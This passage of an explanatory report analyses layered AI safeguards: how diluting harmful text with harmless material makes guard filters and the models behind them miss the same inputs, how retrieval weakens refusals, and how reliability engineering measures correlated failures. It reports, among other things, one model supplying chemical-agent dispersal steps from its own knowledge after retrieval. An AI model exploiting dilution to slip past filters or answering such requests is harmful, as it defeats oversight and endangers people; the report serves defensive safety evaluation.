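| Llama Guard 3 | 0.000 | 0.755 | 0.032 |
| Moderation API | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.011 |

These rates describe the filter and the model together, since a harmful translation appears only if the filter passes the text and the model then translates it. We can still infer roughly what Llama Guard 2 did. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated all 94 texts without a filter but produced no harmful translations behind Llama Guard 2, so the filter must have stopped every text. With mixed text, Qwen3 reached a rate of 0.979 behind the same filter, so the filter must have passed at least 92 of the 94.

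Because the filter passed almost everything, the result depended on whether the model itself refused. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, Gemma produced harmful translations of about 10% of the mixed texts, and Llama 3 did so for 50%. A developer who had tested this stack only on plain hate texts would have measured a joint miss rate of zero for all nine models.

The Moderation API did much better than the others, but the test favoured it because it used only the 1,357 texts that the API had already recognised as harmful in their plain form. Any harmful texts the API missed were excluded. This selection did not guarantee that the API would do well on mixed text, but it probably helped, because texts that a filter recognises easily may remain recognisable when diluted. A fair comparison would need texts chosen by people or by several different filters.

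### Why dilution weakens both layers

Adding harmless text to a harmful input makes filters less likely to catch it, partly because the input gets longer but mostly because a smaller share of it is harmful. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separated the two effects by testing 13 open filters, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting. When harmful texts were surrounded by harmless Wikipedia passages, the filters caught 76% of them in the shortest inputs and 25% in the longest, which ran to about 32,000 words. When the inputs were instead lengthened by repeating the harmful text, the share caught fell only from 85% to 68%.

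In a similar control on refusals, Chu and colleagues repeated a harmful text to make the input longer. This had little effect on the harmful-response rate for most of their models, but the rate rose by up to 0.08 for Llama 2 and up to 0.21 for Llama 3 when the input approached the longest they could handle.

Part of the explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the words it has read when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so words compete for them. Suppose an input has m harmful words and n harmless ones, and an average harmful word gets σ times as much attention as a harmless one. If the filter's own instructions are left aside, the harmful words together receive this share of the attention:

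A = σm / (σm + n)

With 100 harmful words and σ = 10, the share is 53% when there are 900 harmless words and 9% when there are 9,900. Each harmful word stands out as much in the second case as in the first, but the harmless words together now outweigh the harmful ones.

Chen and colleagues measured this in six of the filters. From the shortest to the longest inputs, attention to the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five, and as it fell, the filters leaned less towards the verdict "unsafe". Giving the filters only the harmful part raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Giving them an equal amount of random harmless text instead lowered it to 24.0%, so the gain did not come from shortening the input. But reduced attention probably explains only part of the missed detections. When the researchers artificially strengthened attention to the harmful text in the parts of each filter that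 respond to it most, detection rose by at most 6.4 percentage points on average.

The models that the filters protect use the same attention mechanism, so dilution plausibly weakens their refusals in the same way, although Chen and colleagues examined only filters. Filters and models also share a gap in their training. Developers train and test filters almost entirely on short texts, and safety training for models seems to include few harmless tasks that contain harmful material.

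Dilution is therefore a shared cause of failure, since it can make a filter pass a text and also make the model less likely to refuse it. Both layers do fairly well on concentrated harmful text and badly on diluted text, so their misses fall on the same inputs. Multiplying their average miss rates then underestimates how often both layers miss.

### Newer filters

The newest Llama Guard tested by Chu and colleagues dates from 2024, but later filters have the same problem to very different degrees. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 caught 55.5% of harmful texts in the shortest inputs and 7.3% in the longest. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 86.4% to almost zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard held up best, falling from 83.7% to 68.9%. Most of the filters did not raise many more false alarms on longer inputs, so a developer who tracked only false alarms would have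 seen little sign of the problem.

Much smaller additions can also change a filter's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters (three Llama Guard models and two general OpenAI models) on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages that a search component had retrieved. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. With harmless requests, about 14% of the verdicts changed, but two-thirds of those changes were corrections. Harmless reference text seems to push verdicts towards "safe", which reduces false alarms and increases misses.

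A single passage changed nearly as many verdicts as ten did. She et al. conclude that the length of the context is probably not the main cause. Their result may be compatible with dilution, though, because each passage had at least 1,000 characters, or roughly 160 words. If a request has 15 words, the first passage cuts its share of the input from 100% to under 10%, so further passages can reduce that share by much less.

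The repairs that She and colleagues tried did not help much. Telling the filters to ignore retrieved documents reduced the number of changed verdicts in several cases, but for four of the five filters, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests were errors. Letting the larger OpenAI model reason for longer lowered its rate of changed verdicts by only 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for responses. Since these filters already had the job of checking for harm, asking a model to check first, which worked well on plain hate texts, may do less for mixed text.

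### Harmful questions and retrieved answers

In systems that retrieve documents, the user's request can be harmful while most of the material is harmless. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval can make a model less safe even when the model and the documents are each safe on their own.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) looked for the reason in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, using 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles answer. They gave each question to five open models in four ways: with no documents, with a set that included the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. All five models gave the most unsafe responses when the set included the answer. Llama 3.1 answered 6.4% of the harmful questions correctly without documents and 41.3% with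 the answer available. For Ministral 3, the figures were 26.0% and 90.7%. Some of this increase reflects knowledge more than willingness, since a model cannot give a correct answer it does not know. But the increase also means that a safety test without retrieval can make a model look safer than it will be with documents to read.

Responses were safer with random harmless documents than with no documents, but many of the safe responses stated only that the documents did not contain the answer. That protection disappears once a search finds a page that does, so the result may not contradict the idea that harmless text weakens refusals.

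When given documents on the same topic, four models stayed close to their original rates or fell below them, but Qwen 2.5 became less safe. It refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given related documents that lacked the answer, it noted that the information was missing and then supplied steps from its own knowledge. The exact rates are uncertain because Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran each test once and relied on three automatic judges that agreed only moderately, though the overall trends were similar whichever judge they used.

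### Reading the input in pieces

If dilution causes the misses, a filter should do better when it reads a long input in short pieces and blocks the whole input if any piece looks harmful, because a harmful paragraph then makes up most of its piece. In the trial by Chu and colleagues, splitting inputs into pieces of at most 300 words cut GPT-5.2's harmful-response rate from 0.957 to 0.170 with Llama Guard 2 as the filter, and from 0.755 to 0.032 with Llama Guard 3. The model itself still received the mixed text and was as likely as before to translate it. Repairing the filter alone prevented most of the joint failures, because dilution no longer affected both layers so strongly.

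Chen and colleagues tested a similar method that adjusts the size of the pieces to the length of the input. Across six filters and five sets of tests, it raised detection scores by an average of 22 points. The gain was about 40 points for two of Nvidia's Nemotron filters but close to zero for PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which were already better at handling long inputs.

The method costs more computation and can raise more false alarms, since every piece gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. If a filter wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability f, and its errors on different pieces are independent, the probability that it blocks a harmless input of N pieces is:

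1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With f at 1%, a harmless document of 20 pieces has an 18% chance of being blocked. The real figure is probably lower, because false alarms tend to cluster in documents on sensitive subjects, but it can still be far too high for an ordinary service. Chu and colleagues did not measure false alarms on harmless documents, as every input in their filter trial contained hate text. Three of the five tests by Chen and colleagues used a score that counts both false alarms and misses, but they sampled harmful and harmless texts in similar numbers. In ordinary use, harmful texts are rare and false alarms matter more.

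Checking text in very small pieces can cause many false alarms. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested how well three general language models judged comments one sentence at a time. Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic comments, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were actually toxic. Those figures imply false alarms on about 30% of the harmless comments. At that rate, and with independent errors, a harmless text of ten sentences would have a 97% chance of being blocked. A dedicated filter should do better than a general model with a short prompt, but piece size is still a compromise, because larger pieces give fewer chances for false alarms but allow more dilution.

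Ghorbanpour and Fraser also point out that reading sentences separately ignores how they interact. A paragraph may be harmful only when combined with another, or a quotation may be harmless only because the next paragraph condemns it. Splitting text into smaller pieces also doesn't help with harm that a filter would not detect even in isolation. The filter in the medical assistant would pass the page about the herbal extract even if it checked that page by itself.

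## How failure rates combine across layers

When dilution makes a filter and the model behind it miss the same texts, the stack lets through more harmful text than one would expect from multiplying their separate miss rates. Reliability engineers met the same problem with pumps and valves long before language models existed. Their formulas and some elementary statistics show how large the difference can be.

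### The product rule

Suppose a developer tests a stack of two filters on 1,000 bad passages. The first filter misses 100 of them, so its miss rate is 10%. The second filter matters only for those 100, because the first has already stopped the other 900. If the second filter misses 10 of the 100, the joint miss rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In symbols:

P = p₁ × q

Here P is the joint miss rate, p₁ is the first layer's miss rate, and q is the second layer's miss rate on the cases that the first one missed. This equation holds for any two layers. The product rule replaces q with p₂, the second layer's miss rate on all bad cases:

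P = p₁ × p₂

Replacing q with p₂ is correct only if the layers are independent. It is easier because a developer can measure p₂ by testing the second layer alone, whereas measuring q requires running both layers on the same cases. If k layers are independent, their joint miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the chance of all safeguards failing together depends on whether they fail independently. They imagine ten techniques for keeping an AI system safe, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, the probability is still 10%. A single technique that fails 1% of the time would fail a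 tenth as often as the ten correlated ones, but far more often than the ten independent ones.

The figure of one in ten billion is also very sensitive to shared failures. If one bad case in 1,000 defeats all ten techniques, the joint failure rate is at least 0.1%, which is ten million times higher. No one could confirm such a low rate by testing, either. A tester who sees no joint failures in n cases can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n, so confirming one in ten billion would take about 30 billion cases.

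Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions than existing techniques do, even if it fails more often. The equation with q shows why. Suppose the existing layer misses 10% of bad cases, and a developer can add one of two filters. Filter A misses 10% of all bad cases but half of those that get past the existing layer, so the joint miss rate would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. Filter B misses 30% of all bad cases, but its misses are independent of the existing layer's, so the joint miss rate would be 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. Filter B is the better addition, even though it misses three times as many bad cases on its own.

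### Correlation between two layers

The miss correlation φ measures how much two layers' misses overlap. To calculate it, we score each layer 1 for every bad case it misses and 0 for every one it stops. A layer's average score is its miss rate. The product of the two layers' scores for a case is 1 only when both miss it, so the average product is the joint miss rate P.

Under independence P would equal p₁p₂, so the difference P − p₁p₂ measures the departure from independence. Statisticians call this difference the covariance. Dividing it by the standard deviation of each layer's scores, which is √(p(1 − p)) for scores of 0 and 1, gives the correlation:

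φ = (P − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

P = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this equation to layered safeguards that protect language models against jailbreaks. The equation is exact for any two layers that receive the same inputs, and it becomes the product rule when φ is zero.

If each layer misses 10% of bad cases, p₁p₂ is 0.01 and √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) is 0.09. If φ, the correlation between the layers' misses, is 0.4, the probability that both miss a bad case is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%.

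| φ | Joint miss rate | Second layer's misses per 100 cases that the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

Even a φ of 0.1, which many researchers would call a weak correlation, nearly doubles the joint miss rate. The relative effect is larger for more accurate layers. If both layers miss only 1% of bad cases, the product rule gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%, but a φ of 0.1 raises it to 0.109%, almost eleven times as much.

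The reason is easiest to see when both layers have the same miss rate p. Dividing the equation for P by p gives the second layer's miss rate on the cases that reach it:

q = p + φ(1 − p)

If φ is positive, q can never fall below φ, however accurate the layers become. At a φ of 0.4, the second layer misses 46% of the cases that get past the first when each layer has a miss rate of 10%, and still misses 40.6% when each has a miss rate of 1%. Improving both layers makes the whole stack safer, but while φ stays at 0.4, the second layer can stop at most 60% of the cases that the first one misses.

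Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a correlated layer is still useful. Adding a second layer lowers the joint miss rate by p₁(1 − q), which is more than zero whenever the second layer stops anything the first one missed. In the example with a φ of 0.4, it cuts the miss rate from 10% to 4.6%. The joint miss rate can even be lower than the product rule predicts. Two layers that each miss 10% of cases but never miss the same case have a φ of −0.11 and a joint miss rate of zero.

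Alotaibi and Ahmed also note that the equation is limited by its assumption that both layers receive the same input. A deployed stack usually runs its layers in sequence, and one layer may rewrite the prompt or add instructions to it, so the next layer receives a different input from the one it was tested on alone. In that case, only a test of the assembled stack gives the true joint miss rate.

The values of p₁, p₂ and φ also depend on the test cases. If a layer misses nothing, as seems to have happened with Llama Guard 2 on undiluted hate texts, φ is undefined because its formula divides by zero. The absence of joint misses in such a test is therefore not evidence that the layers fail independently.

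### Why φ has a ceiling

φ can reach 1 only if two layers miss exactly the same cases, and that requires equal miss rates. Suppose one layer misses 50 of 1,000 bad cases and another misses 200. At most, the layers can share 50 misses. The less accurate layer must then miss 150 cases that the other one stops, so the two sets of misses cannot match perfectly.

The largest possible overlap occurs when P equals the smaller miss rate. Putting P = p₁ into the formula for φ, with p₁ as the smaller rate, gives the ceiling:

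φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

For miss rates of 5% and 20%, the maximum φ is √(0.04 / 0.19), or about 0.46. At that value, the less accurate layer adds nothing, because it misses everything the other layer misses. A developer who thought φ could always reach 1 might see 0.46 and expect the layer to help.

The same φ can therefore describe very different stacks. If φ is 0.4 and both layers miss 10% of cases, the second layer stops 54 of every 100 cases that get past the first. If the miss rates are instead 5% and 20%, the joint miss rate is 4.5%, so the less accurate layer stops only about 10 of every 100 cases that get past the other. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out, accounts for this by also dividing each φ by its ceiling.

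### Failures with a shared cause

With three or more layers, each layer's miss rate and the φ for each pair are not enough to determine the joint miss rate. Suppose three layers each miss 100 of 1,000 bad cases, and every pair has a φ of 0.4, which means it shares 46 misses. If all three pairs share the same 46 cases, the joint miss rate is 4.6%. If each pair shares a different 46, no case gets past all three layers, and the joint miss rate is zero.

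To calculate the combined failure rate of a larger stack, we need an assumption about how often layers fail together. Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, supplied a simple one, now called the beta-factor model. It divides each layer's misses into two parts. A fraction β comes from a cause that defeats every layer at once, and the rest occur independently in each layer.

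If each layer has a miss rate of p, the shared cause accounts for βp and the layer's own causes account for (1 − β)p. All k layers miss a case either because the shared cause is present or because each one happens to miss it for its own reasons:

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵏ

With p = 10% and β = 0.1, the shared part is 1% and each layer's own part is 9%. Two layers have a joint miss rate of 1% + 0.81% = 1.81%. For three layers it is 1% + 0.07% = 1.07%. (Adding the two parts is a slight approximation, because both kinds of cause can be present in the same case. The exact figure for two layers is 1.82%.)

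| Layers, each missing 10% | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 4.36% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 4.02% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 4.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 4.00% |

Additional layers reduce only the second part of the formula, so the joint miss rate never falls below βp. When β is 0.1, the second layer achieves most of the possible reduction, the third achieves most of what remains, and further layers make almost no difference.

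In the medical example, the shared cause is that no filter checks for false claims stated calmly. If such claims make up 1% of bad passages and each filter misses 10% of all bad passages, β is 0.1. A tenth filter of the same kind would not stop the page about the herbal extract.

For two layers with equal miss rates, β and φ are usually close. In the example with 10% miss rates, a β of 0.1 corresponds to a φ of 0.09, and a β of about 0.43 corresponds to a φ of 0.4. However, φ only describes how two layers behaved on a set of cases, whereas the beta-factor model also predicts what a third or tenth layer would add. That prediction depends on the assumption that a shared cause defeats every layer.

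### How nuclear engineers choose β

The NRC's 1988 guidance uses the beta factor to identify which shared failures deserve closer study. Analysts begin with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would disable a system. For each group of similar components, they add one event that makes the whole group fail at once. Its probability is β times the failure probability of a single component, and the guidance suggests 0.1 "or some other conservative value" for β. If the shared event hardly affects the result even at that value, the analysts can ignore it; otherwise, they study it in detail.

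If analysts don't add the shared event, they may not see that the three components could fail together. A large plant has so many combinations of failures that their software discards the least likely ones, often including three independent failures because their joint probability is so small. The shared event is much more probable, so it stays in the calculation.

The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests the same starting value and calls it "presumably conservative", meaning probably too high. Engineers therefore expect β to be below 0.1 for most reactor equipment.

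That expectation does not apply to AI safeguards. The value of 0.1 is meant for groups of similar parts, such as identical pumps, and both the NRC and the IAEA treat components of fully different design as practically independent. They make an exception for components that contain identical parts, such as two pumps that differ only in what drives them. By this rule, two filters from different companies might count as independent, even if both companies trained them to detect the same things. A pump does not interpret what flows through it, but every filter in a stack has to classify the same text, and some texts are hard for all of them.

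### When only some of the layers fail

The beta-factor model assumes that a failure affects either one layer or all of them. This makes no difference for a stack of two, but for larger stacks it can overstate the danger, because a condition that defeats two layers may leave a third unaffected. The NRC's 1988 guidance describes the model as a conservative approximation for any number of components.

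More detailed models give partial failures their own probabilities. The alpha-factor model, which the IAEA preferred in 1992, uses the share of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Suppose that in 100 recorded failure events in groups of three pumps, one pump failed in 90, two failed together in 7, and all three failed in 3. The alpha factors are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A beta-factor model would have to treat the seven double failures either as failures of all three pumps or as unrelated single failures.

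The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) still covers the beta-factor model, along with two models that have several parameters, the alpha-factor model and the multiple Greek letter model. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* gives values for these two more detailed models, based on reports of equipment failures at nuclear plants. The 2020 update used the most recent 15 years of data.

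Joint failures are rare, so engineers need records from many nuclear plants. The IAEA considered it highly unlikely that any single plant would have enough data of its own. AI developers are in a better position because they can run thousands of bad cases through every layer in a day and count how many get past one, two or all of them. Choosing test cases that resemble the inputs the system will receive in use is harder.

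### What a stack is worth in independent layers

Measuring how much a stack has lost through shared failures requires comparing its joint miss rate with the rate expected if its layers failed independently. If each layer misses 10%, a joint miss rate of 1% matches the product rule for two layers but is ten times the 0.1% expected for three. Yang therefore converts the joint miss rate into multiplication-equivalent layers, the number of independent layers that would produce the same result.

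If n independent layers each had a miss rate of g, their joint miss rate would be gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the observed joint miss rate P and solving for n gives:

n = ln P / ln g

Yang sets g to the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for k layers is the kth root of their product. The formula therefore gives exactly k when the layers are independent, even if some are more accurate than others.

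In one of Yang's tests, two language models judged actions that an AI agent proposed. Each judge alone missed 10.5% of the actions it should have blocked, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% that the product rule predicts. The pair was equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers (ln 0.052 / ln 0.105). In the beta-factor model, the same figures give a β of about 0.46, more than four times the value nuclear engineers use as a cautious starting point.

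Under the beta-factor model, P approaches βp as the number of layers grows, so n approaches 1 + ln β / ln p. With a 10% miss rate and a β of 0.1, that limit is exactly 2, so even a hundred such layers give no more protection than two independent ones.

A value above 1 does not always mean that the extra layers help. Suppose one layer misses 5% of bad cases, and another misses 50%, including everything that the first one misses. The less accurate layer is useless, and the joint miss rate is 5%. But the geometric mean of the two rates is 15.8%, so the formula gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.158, or about 1.6 layers. This is the lowest value possible for that pair. In general, the floor is:

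floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln g

The floor is 1 only when all the layers have the same miss rate, and it rises as their miss rates diverge. Yang reports it next to every result and also rescales n so that the floor becomes 0 and full independence becomes 1:

(n − floor) / (k − floor)

If the joint miss rate of that pair were 4% instead of 5%, n would be about 1.75, close to two full layers, but the rescaled value would be only 0.32. The less accurate layer would remove a fifth of the other layer's misses, whereas an independent layer with the same miss rate would remove half.

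n is useful for deciding whether to improve the layers a stack already has or to look for a layer that fails on different inputs, but it does not measure how safe the stack is. Two independent layers that each miss half of all bad cases have an n of 2 and let through 25%. Two layers that each miss 1%, with a φ of 0.4, have an n of only 1.2 but let through 0.4%, so the second stack is the better choice.

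A small test may not show how many independent layers a stack is worth. If three layers each miss 10% of bad cases and are independent, a test with 560 bad cases, the number Yang used, should produce fewer than one joint miss on average. If the test finds none, we can be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below about 0.5%, which would make the stack worth at least 2.3 independent layers. The test can't establish whether it is worth three.

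### False alarms add up

An additional layer can only lower the joint miss rate or leave it unchanged, but it has the opposite effect on harmless cases. Yang points out that harm gets through only if every layer misses it, whereas a single layer is enough to raise a false alarm. The formula for a filter that reads a document in pieces applies again, with k layers instead of N pieces. If each layer stops a harmless case with probability f, independently of the others, the stack stops it with probability:

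1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If five independent layers each wrongly stop 1% of harmless cases, together they stop 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of them. This is close to 5%, the sum of the five rates, because two layers rarely raise a false alarm on the same case.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and has two independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests and stop 1% of harmless ones. A third independent layer with the same error rates would catch about one more harmful request and stop about 980 more harmless ones. That trade-off may be reasonable if the harmful request is for help with a biological weapon, but it is hard to justify if the request is for a rude poem.

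The developer could instead limit the share of harmless cases that the whole stack stops. To keep that total at 1%, the developer would have to hold each of five independent layers to about 0.2%. Each layer would need a less strict setting, and would therefore miss more harmful cases than the developer measured when that layer had the full 1% to itself.

Correlation between layers makes joint misses more common but lowers the stack's total false alarm rate. If all five layers stop the same 1% of harmless cases, the stack stops only that 1%. With two layers at 1% each, the total is 1.99% if their false alarms are independent and about 1.59% if their false alarms have a correlation of 0.4. The best combination would be layers that miss different harmful cases but raise false alarms on the same harmless ones. Since misses and false alarms occur on different cases, a developer has to measure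 the two correlations separately.

A system can also reduce false alarms by requiring agreement between layers before it stops anything. For example, three independent layers might each miss 10% of bad cases and stop 1% of harmless ones. If any one of them can stop a case, the system misses 0.1% of bad cases and stops 3% of harmless ones. If two of the three must agree, it stops only 0.03% of harmless cases but misses 2.8% of bad ones, because a bad case then gets through whenever at least two layers miss it.

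## Why separately built safeguards fail on the same inputs

Separately built safeguards can miss the same inputs even when different teams wrote different code. The formulas for joint failure include a figure for this overlap but do not explain it. Some of the clearest evidence on why it happens still comes from software engineers in the 1970s and 1980s. Like a developer who buys filters from two companies today, they expected different teams to make different mistakes, and they tried to test this.

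### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. With three versions, the system goes wrong only if at least two fail on the same input. If failures were independent, this would be rare even for mediocre programs, and at least one advocate suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the wing slats and flaps of its A310.

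*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of the idea. Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that this check would not remove the faults they had in common.

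They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, these failure rates would have led two or more versions to fail together on about 127 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Three or more versions should have failed together on fewer than one input, but this happened on 704.

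The distance between the two universities made no obvious difference. One version from Irvine failed on 97 inputs, and a version from Virginia also failed on 94 of them. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Some of these failures came from identical mistakes. The program has to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle measured at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of geometry rather than the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier team found ambiguities in it.

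But versions can fail together without containing the same mistake. Knight and Leveson later explained, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. These faults caused failures on the same input because it required a calculation that was easy to get wrong in several ways. Four students did make the same mistake, wrongly assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, yet it made two versions fail on the same input only eight times. Comparing how two programs work is therefore a poor substitute for counting how often they fail together.

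About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and when they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also suggested that testing removes unusual faults more easily than common ones, because test designers have the same misconceptions as programmers. If so, testing each version separately makes it more reliable but leaves it with a larger proportion of shared faults.

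### The dispute that followed

The strongest objections came from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a casual classroom exercise. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a stricter process, with requirements for diversity and rules for isolation and communication between teams. He conjectures that this process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use.

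Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. The average version in their experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one UCLA study, although that study may have used deliberately difficult tests. A later UCLA study had found few identical faults among six versions, but its published results included no test of whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. A NASA team ran such a test on twenty programs written under a process close to the one UCLA recommended, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. The team included John Kelly, one of the critics.

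This is strong evidence for Knight and Leveson on the narrow question of independence, but N-version programming is still useful. In their experiment, taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, or about seventeenfold. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold, so assuming independence would have greatly overstated the benefit.

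*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) found no reports of catastrophic failures caused by software design faults in industrial systems that used separately developed versions of the same program, but too little public data to establish whether other methods would have achieved as much for the same money. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because separating the teams would have restricted the contact between software and system engineers that helps to catch errors in the requirements. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) concluded that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently in systems that must almost never fail.

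### Some inputs are harder than others

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows mathematically that versions of a program can fail together even if their programmers never influence each other. It models a large population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of these programs that would fail on it.

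Suppose we pick two programs at random from this population. On one particular input, the first fails with probability θ(x), and so does the second. Since we picked them separately, the probability that both fail on it is θ(x)². To find the joint failure rate over all inputs, we average this square, counting each input as often as it occurs in use. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

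P = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is what the product rule predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult. So if some of these inputs are harder than others, two versions from one population will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts.

For example, suppose half the inputs defeat 1% of versions and the other half defeat 19%. The mean difficulty is 10%, so the product rule gives a joint failure rate of 1%. The correct rate is the average of 0.01² and 0.19², which is 1.81%. The difference of 0.81 percentage points is the variance of difficulty across inputs.

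The same result follows from working out which inputs the first version is likely to fail on. If it fails, there is a 95% chance that the input came from the harder half, because failures are nineteen times as common there. The second version is then probably handling a hard input, so its chance of failing rises from 10% to 18.1%, even though neither programmer copied the other and neither version affects the other when it runs.

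The beta-factor model also gave 1.81% for two layers that each miss 10% of bad cases and have a β of 0.1, but the two models give very different results for more than two layers.

| Layers, each missing 10% | Independent | Half the inputs at 1%, half at 19% | Beta-factor model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.34% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.012% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.000003% | 1.00% |

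In the example with two levels of difficulty, each additional layer stops about 81% of what reaches it, because even the hardest inputs defeat only 19% of versions. The beta-factor model is roughly equivalent to assuming that 1% of inputs defeat every version and the rest defeat 9% of versions. The value of adding many similar layers therefore depends on whether some inputs defeat nearly all of them. Tests of a single pair can't show whether such inputs exist, because the two models make identical predictions for pairs.

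The joint miss rate also depends on the mix of inputs, which an attacker can choose. If an attacker sends only inputs from the harder half, each layer misses 19% of them and both layers miss 3.61%, twice the joint miss rate for ordinary inputs. Every input in that half is equally difficult, so the misses are independent and the miss correlation φ is zero. φ can therefore be low even when inputs get through both layers much more often.

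### Designs with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same population. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions developed in different ways, for which different inputs may be hard. Let θ_A(x) be the difficulty of an input for versions built by method A, and θ_B(x) its difficulty for versions built by method B. The probability that one version of each kind fails on the input is θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging over inputs gives:

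P = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. Suppose 19% of A's versions and 1% of B's fail on each input in one half of the inputs, and these rates are swapped in the other half. Each method still fails on 10% of inputs overall. But the chance that both fail on any given input is 0.01 × 0.19, so the joint failure rate is 0.19%, less than a fifth of the 1% that independence predicts.

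A designer can therefore do better than independence by combining safeguards that find different inputs difficult. In the medical example, the page about the herbal extract has a difficulty close to 100% for filters that look for planted instructions or abuse, but it may be quite easy for a component that looks up each medical claim in a list of approved treatments. That component would probably miss planted instructions that contain no medical claim, many of which a filter would catch.

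Littlewood and colleagues distinguish diversity in how people develop two versions of a program, diversity in the resulting programs, and diversity in how those programs fail. The first two are useful only to the extent that they produce the third. Even very different methods may not have a negative covariance, because an input can be hard for both for the same reason. In the experiments on dilution, a long document with one harmful paragraph was hard for both a filter and the model behind it, although the two have different jobs.

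### What AI safeguards have in common

The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared a specification and an ordinary understanding of geometry. AI safeguards often share much more. A filter, a model trained to refuse harmful requests and a judge may all be language models that learned from largely the same public text, so they may have picked up the same misconceptions. They may also come from the same model family. Three of the four filters that Chu and colleagues placed in front of translation models were successive versions of Meta's Llama Guard.

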